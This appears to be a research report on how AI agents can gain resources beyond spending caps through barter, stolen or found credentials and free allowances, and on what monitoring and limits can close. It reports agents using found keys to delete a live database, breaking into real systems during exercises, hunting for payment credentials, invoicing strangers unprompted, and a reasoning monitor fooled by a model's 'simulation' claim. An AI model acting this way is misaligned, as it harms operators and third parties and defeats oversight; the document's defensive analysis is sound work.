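The operator may own the program in the hosting example, depending on its contracts and the law on AI-written work. If the agent adapts code it wrote earlier for the operator, it may be giving away something the operator meant to keep. The firm also takes a risk, since the operator might later demand that the firm stop using the program.

Trading away data can cost the operator far more than the agent gets in return. An agent might trade a customer list for $200 of server time, and the operator might then lose thousands of dollars in business or legal claims. The operator may not notice the trade for months because it still has its copy of the list. A payment cap doesn't stop an agent from trading data for less than it is worth, because the cap limits only payments.

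Project Deal suggests that people may not notice when their agent makes a poor bargain. In two of the four markets, some employees' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Yet the employees rated both models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the midpoint. A bad swap would probably be even harder to notice, because there would be no prices to compare.

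### Checking quality

It is easy to check that a server is running, but code that looks finished can fail a month later. A firm that trades $200 of server time for a program, then spends two hours testing it, may lose most of what it gained from the trade.

On EvoMap, agents can attach tests meant to prove that their instructions work. Ye and colleagues found that 66% of the instruction templates they examined had no tests, and another 18% had only tests that could never fail, such as a command that prints text. The researchers also published items with invented performance figures. Changing only these figures moved an item's quality score from the bottom 2% of approved items to the top quarter.

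A platform could run the tests itself and grant credits only when another agent uses an item successfully. Agents would then publish fewer worthless items, but an agent with useful work might wait weeks for its credits. Someone with several agents could also have them use one another's items to earn credits.

### Fair market value

Tax authorities also have to value trades that involve no money. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires both sides of a barter trade to count the fair market value of what they receive as income in the year they receive it, according to its *Bartering Produces Taxable Income and Reporting Requirements*.

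In the hosting example, the operator would report $200, the price the firm charges paying customers for the same server time. The firm would report the value of the program. The program has no list price, but the firm's willingness to give up $200 of server time for it is some evidence of its value. Uncapped value is defined by a measure close to fair market value, so an operator who kept proper tax records of an agent's swaps would already have most of the numbers needed to calculate it.

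The operator can report a swap only if it knows about it. US law partly solves this problem by requiring barter exchanges to report trades too. The IRS's *Topic no. 420, Bartering income* defines a barter exchange as an organisation whose members contract with one another, or with the exchange, to trade goods or services. The exchange must report its members' trades on Form 1099-B, a tax form sent to both the member and the IRS. The IRS's *Four Facts About Bartering* says this generally applies to online exchanges too.

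Many barter exchanges keep accounts in trade dollars. Don't Mess With Taxes' *Bartering?* explains that the exchange credits the seller and debits the buyer at fair market value. According to TaxSlayer Pro, which makes tax software, the tax form for barter exchanges includes credits a member has received from the exchange. A similar report on an agent could therefore reveal credits the agent had earned but not yet spent.

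### Would barter reporting work for agents?

A reporting duty like this would suit a platform such as EvoMap, which already keeps an account for each member and lets users export their transactions. EvoMap could send an agent's operator the dollar value of whatever the agent earns. It may not count as a barter exchange under existing US rules, though, because it awards some credits for publishing rather than for trades between members.

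AI Horde would be harder to cover. The IRS exempts informal, non-commercial exchanges of similar services, such as babysitting cooperatives, and volunteers who share computing power might qualify for the exemption. Kudos have no market price, so the network would have to estimate the value of the computing. It also couldn't report to the operators of anonymous users. dbzer0 says in *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?* that anyone may use the network for any purpose and that kudos make it unnecessary to worry about who the users are.

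Barter exchanges send Form 1099-B once a year, which is too late to enforce a monthly cap. A version for agents would have to report each trade as it happened and list what the agent gave up. Otherwise, an operator might learn that its agent received $200 of computing but not whether the agent traded away a short program or a customer list.

Reporting every trade would burden small platforms, where a single trade may be worth only a few dollars. A minimum value for reporting would spare them most of the work, but an agent could stay below it by splitting a large trade into small ones. The minimum would therefore have to apply to each agent's monthly total.

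When two parties swap directly, there is no barter exchange to report the trade. The IRS doesn't require people who trade services directly to file Form 1099-B, although they may have to file a different form. In the hosting example, the firm might not know who the agent's operator is, and the agent could be the only one able to tell the operator about the trade.

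## Misused and stolen credentials

Unlike barter, using someone else's credential doesn't require a willing partner, because when an agent presents a valid key or password, the service usually treats the request as the account holder's and charges their account.

Suppose an agent with a cap of $100 a month finds a colleague's key to a model provider in a shared folder and uses it for $300 worth of model time. The provider records the use under the colleague's name and adds $300 to the colleague's bill. The agent hasn't tried to pay for anything, so its cap doesn't stop it, and its uncapped value is $300.

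Reports on AI and credentials often conflate two kinds of case. In one, an agent finds and uses access that nobody gave it for the task. In the other, criminals steal keys to model or cloud services and use or sell them, sometimes with agents doing much of the work. The large bills published so far resulted from criminal theft.

### Agents that used access they came across

Jer Crane, founder of the rental software company PocketOS, described a case from ordinary work, reported in eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. According to the article, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a credential problem in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. Instead of asking Crane what to do, it used a key it found in an unrelated file and deleted a live database and its backups. The agent gained no resources, but rental businesses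 relied on that database for reservations and payments.

*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model searched for credentials on the computer it was using and sometimes obtained them, including some for a messaging service. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

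The most serious cases come from cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In at least three of the four incidents, the model used someone else's credentials.

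In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which fifteen outside systems installed. One of these systems, which belonged to a security company, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

In another incident, an internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down a machine. While searching for the target elsewhere, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and used access tokens and passwords to enter an unrelated organisation's systems. It stopped when it identified the cloud account it was in as unrelated to the exercise. An agent with such access could also rent servers at the account holder's expense.

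In the third case, from January 2026, SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 found a password stored on a third party's system, used it to gain administrator access and then gathered more credentials.

Anthropic's records don't support a useful estimate of how often this behaviour occurs. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe as these four. But in most of the transcripts the model presumably had no chance to use a stranger's credentials, and the count excludes milder cases. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the January incident.

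Simulations give a better idea of how readily models act this way under pressure. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

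### Finishing a task or gaining resources

Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. Axios interprets OpenAI's similar incident, a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the same way. Anthropic likewise reports in its summary of tests on Mythos 5 that the model sometimes acts recklessly "in service of a user's goals" and appears aware that it is crossing a line.

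This is only partly reassuring, because a task can require resources. The email providers that Mythos 5 tried for its PyPI account required a phone number, and phone numbers cost money. So the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, and it stopped trying to pay when it found a free email provider that worked.

This appears to be the closest published case to an agent using credentials to get money for itself, and nobody had asked it to. It sought the money to pay for a phone number to use in the exercise. An agent can pursue resources without valuing them for their own sake if money would remove an obstacle to its task, and a long task is likely to have several such obstacles.

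Operators can also give an agent the task of gaining resources. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, in which the model was told it would be judged only on its bank balance after a year. The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then considered keeping the money because "every dollar counts". The simulation didn't test whether the model would use someone else's credentials, but an agent with those instructions would have a reason to.

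A model's statements about its own motives are weak evidence. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic has since changed its mind. When it showed Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, the model judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task.

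Anthropic has also asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to investigate independently. Until METR reports, the finding that the models had no further goals rests on Anthropic's own analysis.

### METR's stolen key

On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its keys in March and used it for three weeks. The key gave access to publicly available models through METR's account with an AI company.

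A METR researcher had been running agents on a personal rented server, which the researcher meant to be reachable from the internet only through a Google login. The server's app, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days. The attacker found the server and took the key. METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information, and nothing in its account suggests that an agent decided to steal anything.

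Over the three weeks, the attacker used credits that would have cost about $600,000, or roughly $28,600 a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this figure is the credits' commercial value, not a direct loss. METR lost no money because the model developer had given it the credits. The developer paid for the computing, which probably cost less than $600,000.

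METR doesn't report what the attacker did with the credits. An attacker who would otherwise have paid full price would have saved $600,000, while reselling the access at the 5–15% of list price that Poison Claude charges would have brought in between $30,000 and $90,000.

METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice. It runs large experiments, so heavy use looked like research. Its staff were also used to strange errors, including messages that the account had made too many requests, and many of these were false alarms. Not everyone could see on the internal dashboard when the provider was refusing requests because there were too many.

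The remaining reason was that the credits were free, so METR had no bill to check and no budget that could run out. At the time, it also had no way to put a spending limit on this kind of key.

When METR realised that the extra use didn't come from any evaluation, it traced the activity to the researcher's server, revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the AI company. It has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines and now reviews apps before researchers make them public. It also reduced the number of meaningless alerts and added spending alerts to keys "where possible".

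### The Gemini bill and other losses

A small company that pays for its own model use can be ruined much faster. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February 2026, someone used their Google key to run up $82,314.44 in about 48 hours, mostly on Gemini models that produce images and text.

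Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and the developers say it has not offered to reduce the bill. They fear that paying even a third of it could make them insolvent. This account comes from one developer's post on Reddit. Other users made conflicting claims about whether the team had uploaded the key to a public site such as GitHub. The developers deny knowingly exposing it.

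In May 2024, Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated that a thief with stolen cloud access could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day in model use. By September, it had raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day for newer models. Both were worst-case estimates, which assumed that the thief used as much as the account allowed.

The figures for 2026 come from actual thefts, and some are close to Sysdig's lower estimate. The Gemini bill averaged about $41,000 a day, or $1,700 an hour. Kirk mentions a software architect who found $25,000 of unauthorised use on his bill in April, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. KPMG says a stolen key can cost its owner thousands of dollars an hour, somewhat more than in the Gemini case. People are more likely to publicise large losses than small ones, so the typical theft is probably much smaller.

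### Key theft directed by people

In some thefts, people choose the targets and agents do much of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation labeled GTG-50020. The operation broke into an AI vendor's automated testing system and stole the vendor's keys to several model providers. It then used those keys to run its attacks, including further attacks on the vendor. A follow-on campaign attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

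GTG-50020 also opened accounts automatically. Its software completed sign-up forms and passed identity checks, and the operation kept the verified accounts for later use. The accounts were at exchanges and marketplaces, so this isn't evidence that the operation collected free model credits. Some of its agents searched websites for weaknesses without supervision, but a person maintained the list of targets.

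The operation's stated aim was access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of its attempts failed. METR also faced attackers in May 2026 who may have wanted access to advanced models. Uncapped value can't measure what such access is worth, because unreleased models aren't for sale and have no market price.

Anthropic reports two other cases in which people used stolen keys for weeks. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties. In all three cases, the keys came from Anthropic's customers, not Anthropic's own systems.

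According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and hide their identity, because the provider attributes the activity to the key's owner. An agent that used a key on its own initiative would get the same computing power and concealment, and its operator might never see any sign of it.

Operators who buy discounted model access to make an agent's budget last longer can also have their keys stolen. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' prompts to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. An operator whose credentials are sold this way could end up paying for other people's agents.

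### Instructions, exits and monitors

An operator can tell an agent to stay within its task, but the effect may wear off quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

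Giving the agent a way to stop may work better. Anthropic replayed the incident with the internal research model and told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The January incident might have ended the same way. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up prevented it.

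Monitoring software can catch some of the remaining misuse. Anthropic says that its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Operators therefore have good reason to limit what a credential can do, whatever the agent's reasoning.

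### Narrow and short-lived permissions

A narrow credential works only for particular actions or systems. After the PocketOS incident, Aembit, a company that sells access controls for software, recommended that credentials for a test system never work on the live one. It also advised companies to keep searching their files for forgotten keys. Either precaution might have kept the agent from finding a credential that could delete the database.

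METR's key already had fairly narrow permissions. It gave access only to publicly available models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. These restrictions protected METR's secrets but didn't prevent the $600,000 in usage, because someone with a key that works only on public models can still send an enormous number of prompts. A key therefore also needs a limit on how much it can be used.

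Short-lived credentials stop working after a set time, even if no one notices the theft. Okta examined a collection of stolen login data released on 2 August 2026 and found at least 44,791 tokens, of which 1,843 had not yet expired. Some of the tokens weren't for signing in. Expiry had probably made most of the login tokens useless, but a thief could still have tried the rest.

If METR's key had expired after a day, the attacker might have used about $28,600 of credits instead of $600,000. But expiry only helps if the attacker loses access to where the keys are kept, and this one had kept a way back into the server and could perhaps have collected each replacement key. Anthropic describes malware that similarly stays on a victim's computer and passes on new logins as they appear.

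Short key lifetimes also make legitimate work harder. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and legitimate agents may work for just as long. An agent whose key expires every hour needs a way to renew it without a person, and that renewal system is another place from which keys can be stolen.

### Why alerts come too late

An alert doesn't stop a theft until someone reads it and acts. The thief in METR's case used about $1,190 of credits an hour on average. If an alert had gone out at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody had read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief could have used about $75,000 more in those 63 hours.

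The Gemini developers had even less time. If they had set an alert at $360, twice their usual monthly bill, the thief's average rate of spending would have triggered it in about 13 minutes. If they had then slept for eight hours, they would have woken to another $13,700 of charges, more than six years of normal bills.

Alerts also work only if people take them seriously. METR's staff saw errors that could have revealed the theft, but after years of testing new models, they expected such errors. They might have dismissed an extra email about spending too, particularly since METR wasn't paying.

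A hard limit works even when no one is awake to respond. If the Gemini key had stopped working at $500 a month, the developers would have paid $320 more than usual, plus the cost of whatever the thief used before the provider's meter registered it. An hour's delay would have added about $1,700. That would still have been a painful bill for a company that normally spends $180 a month, but it wouldn't have threatened the company's survival.

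Free credits need the same limit, measured at list price. Suppose METR had expected the researcher to use $5,000 of credits a week and set the key's limit at double that, $10,000 a week. The thief could then have used at most $30,000 in three weeks, a reduction of 95%. METR can set such a limit only if the provider offers one. Providers have a reason to offer it, since they pay for the computing when someone steals free credits.

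Limits also interrupt legitimate work. A researcher who starts an unusually large evaluation on Friday could find on Monday that it stopped after an hour. Someone then has to approve a higher limit, and an organisation that gets many such requests may start setting every limit far above what people need.

### Automatic halts and many keys

An automatic halt responds to a sudden change in use, so it can stop spending well before a monthly limit is reached. One of the Gemini developers argued that providers should pause an account, or ask the customer to confirm, when charges become abnormal. The team's usual bill works out to $6 a day. A halt at ten times that amount would have stopped the thief after about two minutes at the thief's average rate of spending.

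The same rule would cut off a start-up whose product had just become popular, just when going offline would hurt it most. The provider could first ask the customer to confirm the spending, but it would have to choose how long to wait for an answer, and each hour of waiting would have cost the Gemini team another $1,700.

Halts work best for customers with steady use. METR's use rises sharply whenever it tests a new model, so a threshold high enough to allow those tests might also have allowed the theft. METR could lower the threshold by giving each project its own key and telling the provider when to expect a large test. That would be more work to manage, but heavy use on a key with no test planned would be much easier to recognise.

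Limits and halts on individual keys do more to protect the keys' owners than to contain whoever is using the keys. The activist in Anthropic's report switched between several stolen keys and blended in with their owners' normal traffic. With 50 stolen keys, each limited to $200 a month, a thief or an agent could still obtain $10,000 of computing in a month without any owner losing more than $200.

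## How much each channel can add to a capped budget

A stolen key can be worth tens of thousands of free trials. To put such different things on one scale, divide the market price of what an agent obtains by its monthly cap. For an agent capped at $100 a month,

months of cap = value obtained ÷ $100.

An average blocked trial, at $8, comes to 0.08 months, or about two days.

| Channel | Event | Value | Months of cap |
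| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free trials | An average trial that Stripe blocked | $8 | 0.08 |
| Promotional credits | Amazon's full credit for a new customer | $200 | 2 |
| Promotional credits | Cloudflare's startup credit | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| Donations | An average gift to the AI Village's 2026 fundraiser | $30 | 0.3 |
| Donations | Andreessen's bitcoin for Truth Terminal | $50,000 | 500 |
| Persuading people to pay | A purchase that an agent talked someone into | No figure | – |
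| Trade credit | A bill that an agent ran up and nobody paid | No figure | – |
| Barter | A swap of an agent's work for computing power | No figure | – |
| Stolen credentials | The Gemini bill | $82,314 | 823 |
| Stolen credentials | METR's key | $600,000 | 6,000 |

No agent is known to have gained any of the larger amounts on its own. Founders apply for startup credits, people controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, and thieves used the two keys.

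The three empty rows have only rough substitutes. Claude added 21.3 pence to the average gift in the canvassing experiment, worth about two hours of the cap. An unpaid computing bill of $10,000, within the range that Stripe's Emily Sands described, would equal 100 months of the cap. The deals in Anthropic's Project Deal averaged $22, about a week of the cap, but the agents mostly traded for money.

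### Why dollar size misleads

Unlike cash, which works almost anywhere, a credit works at only one provider. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number for its PyPI account, a few dollars in a wallet would have helped it more than $100,000 of hosting credit.

An agent also gains nothing from a credit until it uses it. An agent that needs $10 of computing a day would take more than 27 years to use $100,000 in credits. A thief has much less time, because access ends when somebody notices, which took about two days in the Gemini case and three weeks in the METR case.

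Some small allowances renew every month. OpenAI's free model use for customers who share their data is worth very roughly $240 a month, which over a year would be 14 times Amazon's one-off $200.

The dollar value also doesn't indicate how an agent behaved. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) reports a case from October. Test tokens are for trying out software and normally have no market price, so the agent's uncapped value was about zero. An operator who worries about agents taking things should still care more about this case than about a person claiming a second $8 trial.

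### The break-even condition

Another way to judge these amounts is to ask how long they would keep an agent running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the condition for an agent to pay for itself over some period, such as a month:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work.

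Uncapped value lowers the revenue an agent needs when it replaces one of these costs. Let *C* be the total cost, *P* what the operator pays towards it under the cap, and *S* the value of free supplies that the agent would otherwise have had to buy. The condition becomes

E[*R*] ≥ *C* − *P* − *S*.

*S* can be much smaller than the uncapped value. A $1,000 server credit saves only $50 in a month when the server bill is $50. Trade credit only delays a cost, and a barter saves the value received minus the cost of the work given in return.

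For a current running cost, take Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The company gave seven agents $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could, and separately paid about $2,800 for model use:

$2,800 ÷ (7 agents × 72 hours) = $5.56 per agent-hour.

Over 30 days (720 hours), that is $4,000. If model use is the only cost, a $100 monthly cap covers 18 hours, and the agent must earn the other $3,900 to run for the whole month. A $200 credit lowers this to $3,700 for one month. A $100,000 credit equals 1,000 months of the cap, but it covers only 25 months of continuous running, and only if it can buy the right model.

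The hourly cost could be well above or below $5.56. Most of Bottleneck Labs' agents slept for much of the trial, one of them for over 40 hours straight, and the company halted others early, so an hour of actual work cost more. In an earlier Bottleneck Labs trial, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a single agent lost $447 in 24 hours, of which $99.50 came out of its cash. If the rest paid for the model, it cost about $14.50 an hour. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a much lower figure from MiniMax, an AI developer, which claims that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour. At that rate, running the model continuously would cost $720 a month, and a $100 cap would cover just over four days.

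Forecasters disagree about whether these costs are rising. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divides the cost of a task by the time a human would need to do it. In December 2025 he estimated between $0.40 and $350 per human hour, depending on the model and task length, and found moderate evidence that the best agents were getting more expensive by this measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replies that agents' costs relative to human costs have not risen across successive frontier models. If Redwood is right, agents could take on longer jobs and charge more for them without their costs growing faster than their fees.

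### Four levels of independence

Breaking even is one step in a longer progression that *Self-Sovereign Agent* divides into four levels:

1. A human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can stop it by ending the program or revoking its credentials.
2. The agent controls its own money and breaks even, but depends on a particular host or account. Shutting that down stops the agent, however much money it has.
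3. The agent rents new machines and starts copies of itself. It becomes hard to stop once copies appear faster than anyone can take them down.
4. The agent also rewrites its strategies and code as conditions change, so its developer can release it and walk away.

Automaton, a project announced in February 2026, aims for the fourth level. Its developer calls it the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the agent has to pay its own costs from a cryptocurrency wallet, stops if the wallet is empty, and can use profits to fund a copy of itself.

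A large credit can keep an agent running for years without moving it past the first level, because the agent still depends on the provider that issued the credit. By contrast, an agent that received enough cash gifts in a wallet only it controlled could cover its costs without selling anything.

### What agents have earned

In April 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent* found limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods. It cited one developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. But it also cited *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025), which tests agents on real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animation and data analysis. The best agent matched a paid professional on only 2.5% of those projects. The April paper also said that few tests measure revenue and running costs together. *CoffeeBench* (2026)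 now measures both in a simulated coffee trade among six firms. Model use costs an average of $124 per 90-day run, but the income is simulated.

Agents have since become much better at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the July figure for Fable 5 as 16.1%. Companies have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

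These rates give a rough break-even estimate. The Decoder reports that the 240 projects are worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. If clients pay only for work as good as a professional's, Fable 5 would earn an average of about $95 per project (0.158 × $600). The testers let it spend up to $150 per project, so it would lose $55 if it spent the full budget. A credit covering 37% of its costs would offset that loss. Opus 4.8 would earn about $50 per project on a budget of $50, so it would roughly break even.

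The agents may have spent less than their budgets, which would make their results look better. But the projects they can do may be the cheaper ones, and the calculation assumes that they are hired at full price and pay no commission. Agents could earn more from clients who check work carelessly. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as human judges did. One of the model's renders was a picture from an image generator instead of a view of its 3D model.

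Getting hired has been the harder part in practice. A proposal on Manifund, a site for funding projects, describes an agent that received 21.5 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) in August 2026 with instructions to pay for itself. After a month it had earned 1.11 USDC. By the developer's estimate, its server costs about $10 a day, or $300 over 30 days, which is 270 times its income. The developer gives the ratio as 125, which would fit a run of about two weeks. The agent's work was apparently good, since nobody rejected any of its 50 bounty entries and two of them won, one against 128 people, but it made no direct sales.

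The developer then counted what sellers earn through x402. The 15,155 listings brought in about $32,000 in 30 days, and the median listing earned two cents. One gift card seller accounted for 68% of the total. The rest came to about $10,000, enough to run 34 agents at $300 a month. These figures come from one person, though the wallet is public. The developer is now asking for $8,000 in donations to continue for six months, in an appeal the agent drafted. The full amount would be more than 7,000 times what the agent earned.

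Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had no customers, and their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. After email services restricted their messages, two agents used Stripe's invoicing system to bill strangers $12,431 for work nobody had ordered, equal to 124 months of a $100 monthly cap. The company voided the invoices. It had told the agents to make money, but they chose this method themselves. One of them also gave a software developer a code audit in exchange for a post on X recommending its service. This was real barter, but the post has no obvious price and brought in no sales.

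Other trials have gone slightly better. Andon Labs had four models each run a radio station for about six months, starting with $20 each. Barrett Media (2026) puts their combined revenue at a few hundred dollars, including one $45 sponsorship. If the total was $300, each station earned an average of $12.50 a month.

The best result comes from a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs' agent Luna manages. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying in April that the shop was making a profit. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put Luna's spending at about $13,000 in the opening month, so it was early to judge. Luna also had human staff, a three-year lease and, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*, a budget of $100,000.

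Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each and that only one, called Sami, survived. It cautions that this is a sample of one and that nobody has peer-reviewed the methods. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026), a post under the agent's name, reports no revenue after four days. Without later accounts, it is hard to know whether Sami has earned enough to cover its costs or has simply spent very little.

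*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent doesn't need to earn money all the time or at every kind of work, since one profitable niche could be enough. The trials don't rule this out. But free supplies lower an agent's costs without bringing it customers. The agent on Manifund would have needed about $299 of free supplies a month to break even, so it would have depended almost entirely on uncapped value.

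### Small leaks and large events

Most of these channels add little compared with the budgets some agents already have. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let each run spend up to $10,000 in a test of AI research agents. A trial worth $8 is less than 0.1% of that. An operator with such budgets could easily lose more money to one badly planned experiment than to years of free trials.

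This argument is strong for large budgets but weak for small caps. A $200 credit triples what an agent with a $100 cap can obtain that month, and operators are likely to set the smallest caps for the agents they trust least. The official budget may also cover only a small share of what agents spend. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, the agents spent about $360 from their bank accounts and $2,800 on model use that the company paid for, so only 11% of the total came from the accounts.

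A few large events could also outweigh everything else. METR's stolen key was worth as much as 75,000 average trials, so even a tiny chance of such an event would matter. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of obtaining $600,000 of computing would have an expected value of $60 a month, enough for more than seven average trials. That probability is invented, and nobody has published a real one.

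One grant or key could easily be worth more to a single agent than all the small allowances it ever collects. But small allowances can add up to large losses for providers. The trials that Stripe blocked in two months would have cost four AI businesses $4.4 million in computing, more than seven times the value of METR's key.

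## Which channels monitoring can close

A large channel can be easy to close. METR lost the use of $600,000 in credits through a single key, and a weekly limit on that key could have prevented most of the loss. An agent that trades a short program for $20 of server time gains far less, but the trade may never be noticed.

Closing a channel here means keeping what an agent gets through it below a limit that somebody has chosen. Monitoring can do this if five conditions hold:

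1. Someone has a record of the value that reached the agent.
2. Whoever has the record can link it to the agent.
3. They have a reason to act on it.
4. They can act before the agent uses the value.
5. Their action doesn't shut out many legitimate users.

Monitoring can fail if even one condition is unmet. In METR's case, the model developer could see all the usage and knew which account it came from, but METR paid nothing for the credits and so had little reason to check. When thieves' agents use up tokens within minutes, as Roberts describes, a fraud team that reads its reports the next morning is too late to meet the fourth condition.

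### If the operator wants the cap to hold

The first table applies when the operator keeps honest logs and wants to stay within the cap. Free allowances have two rows because credits in the operator's own name need a different control from repeated sign-ups.

| Channel | Record | Link to the agent | Reason to act | In time | Spares legitimate users | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
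| Credits in the operator's name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closable |
| Multi-account abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | If sign-ups need approval | Yes | Mostly closable |
| Donations | Yes | Known wallets only | Yes | Known wallets only | Yes | Partly closable |
| Persuading people to pay | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Hard to close |
| Trade credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closable |
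| Barter | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Hard to close |
| Other people's credentials | Yes | Not needed | Yes | With a hard limit | Mostly | Closable key by key |

Monitoring can close the trade credit channel because the operator can count each order against the cap when the agent places it. Credits in the operator's name are even easier to monitor because the operator already knows about them and only has to record what the agent uses.

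A limit on a key works even if the owner doesn't know whether the prompts come from a colleague, a thief or an agent, so the second condition doesn't apply. But the operator can only limit its own keys and has to rely on other owners to limit theirs.

Persuasion and barter both start with a message, which a careful operator will have logged. But a request for a colleague to buy a dataset looks like ordinary work, and so does an offer to write code. The operator could review every such message before the agent sends it, though this would delay many harmless ones.

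Even a willing operator may be unable to link a record to one agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, the provider's usage log shows their combined use.

### If the operator wants the cap exceeded

If someone other than the operator sets the cap, such as a client, an insurer or a parent company, the operator may want the agent to have more resources than the cap allows. The operator can leave entries out of its logs or run a second agent that nobody else knows about, so only records that outsiders hold are reliable in this case.

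| Channel | Record | Link to the agent | Reason to act | In time | Spares legitimate users | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credits in the operator's name | Yes | To the operator | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-account abuse | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Reducible |
| Donations | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No | Open |
| Persuading people to pay | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Open |
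| Trade credit | Yes | To the operator | If the bill may go unpaid | Yes | Mostly | Limited by the supplier |
| Barter | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No | Partly | Open |
| Other people's credentials | Yes | Not needed | Yes | With a hard limit | Mostly | Closable key by key |

Stolen keys stay near the top of the ranking because their owners lose money whatever the operator wants, although someone with many stolen keys can still combine their limits. Trade credit moves down the ranking because a supplier cares about being paid, not about the agent's cap. A supplier will cut off a customer who looks likely to default, but it will sell $5,000 of data to an operator who pays on time.

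Stopping multi-account abuse depends less on the operator's attitude, because providers have their own reasons to fight it. Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends storing device and address details from each sign-up and looking for accounts that share several of them. Once a provider confirms that one account is abusive, it can use these shared details to find others it missed. Providers do better when they work together, and Stripe's Radar already pools such signals. Bakouch says businesses can use Radar even if they take payments elsewhere.

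Credits in the operator's name would be an easy channel to close, because the provider has the record and knows whose account it is. The channel stays open because the provider wants the customer to use the credits and so has no reason to act. A client could use its contract to require read-only access to the operator's billing pages, for example, and see the credits there. It would still miss any account that the operator didn't mention.

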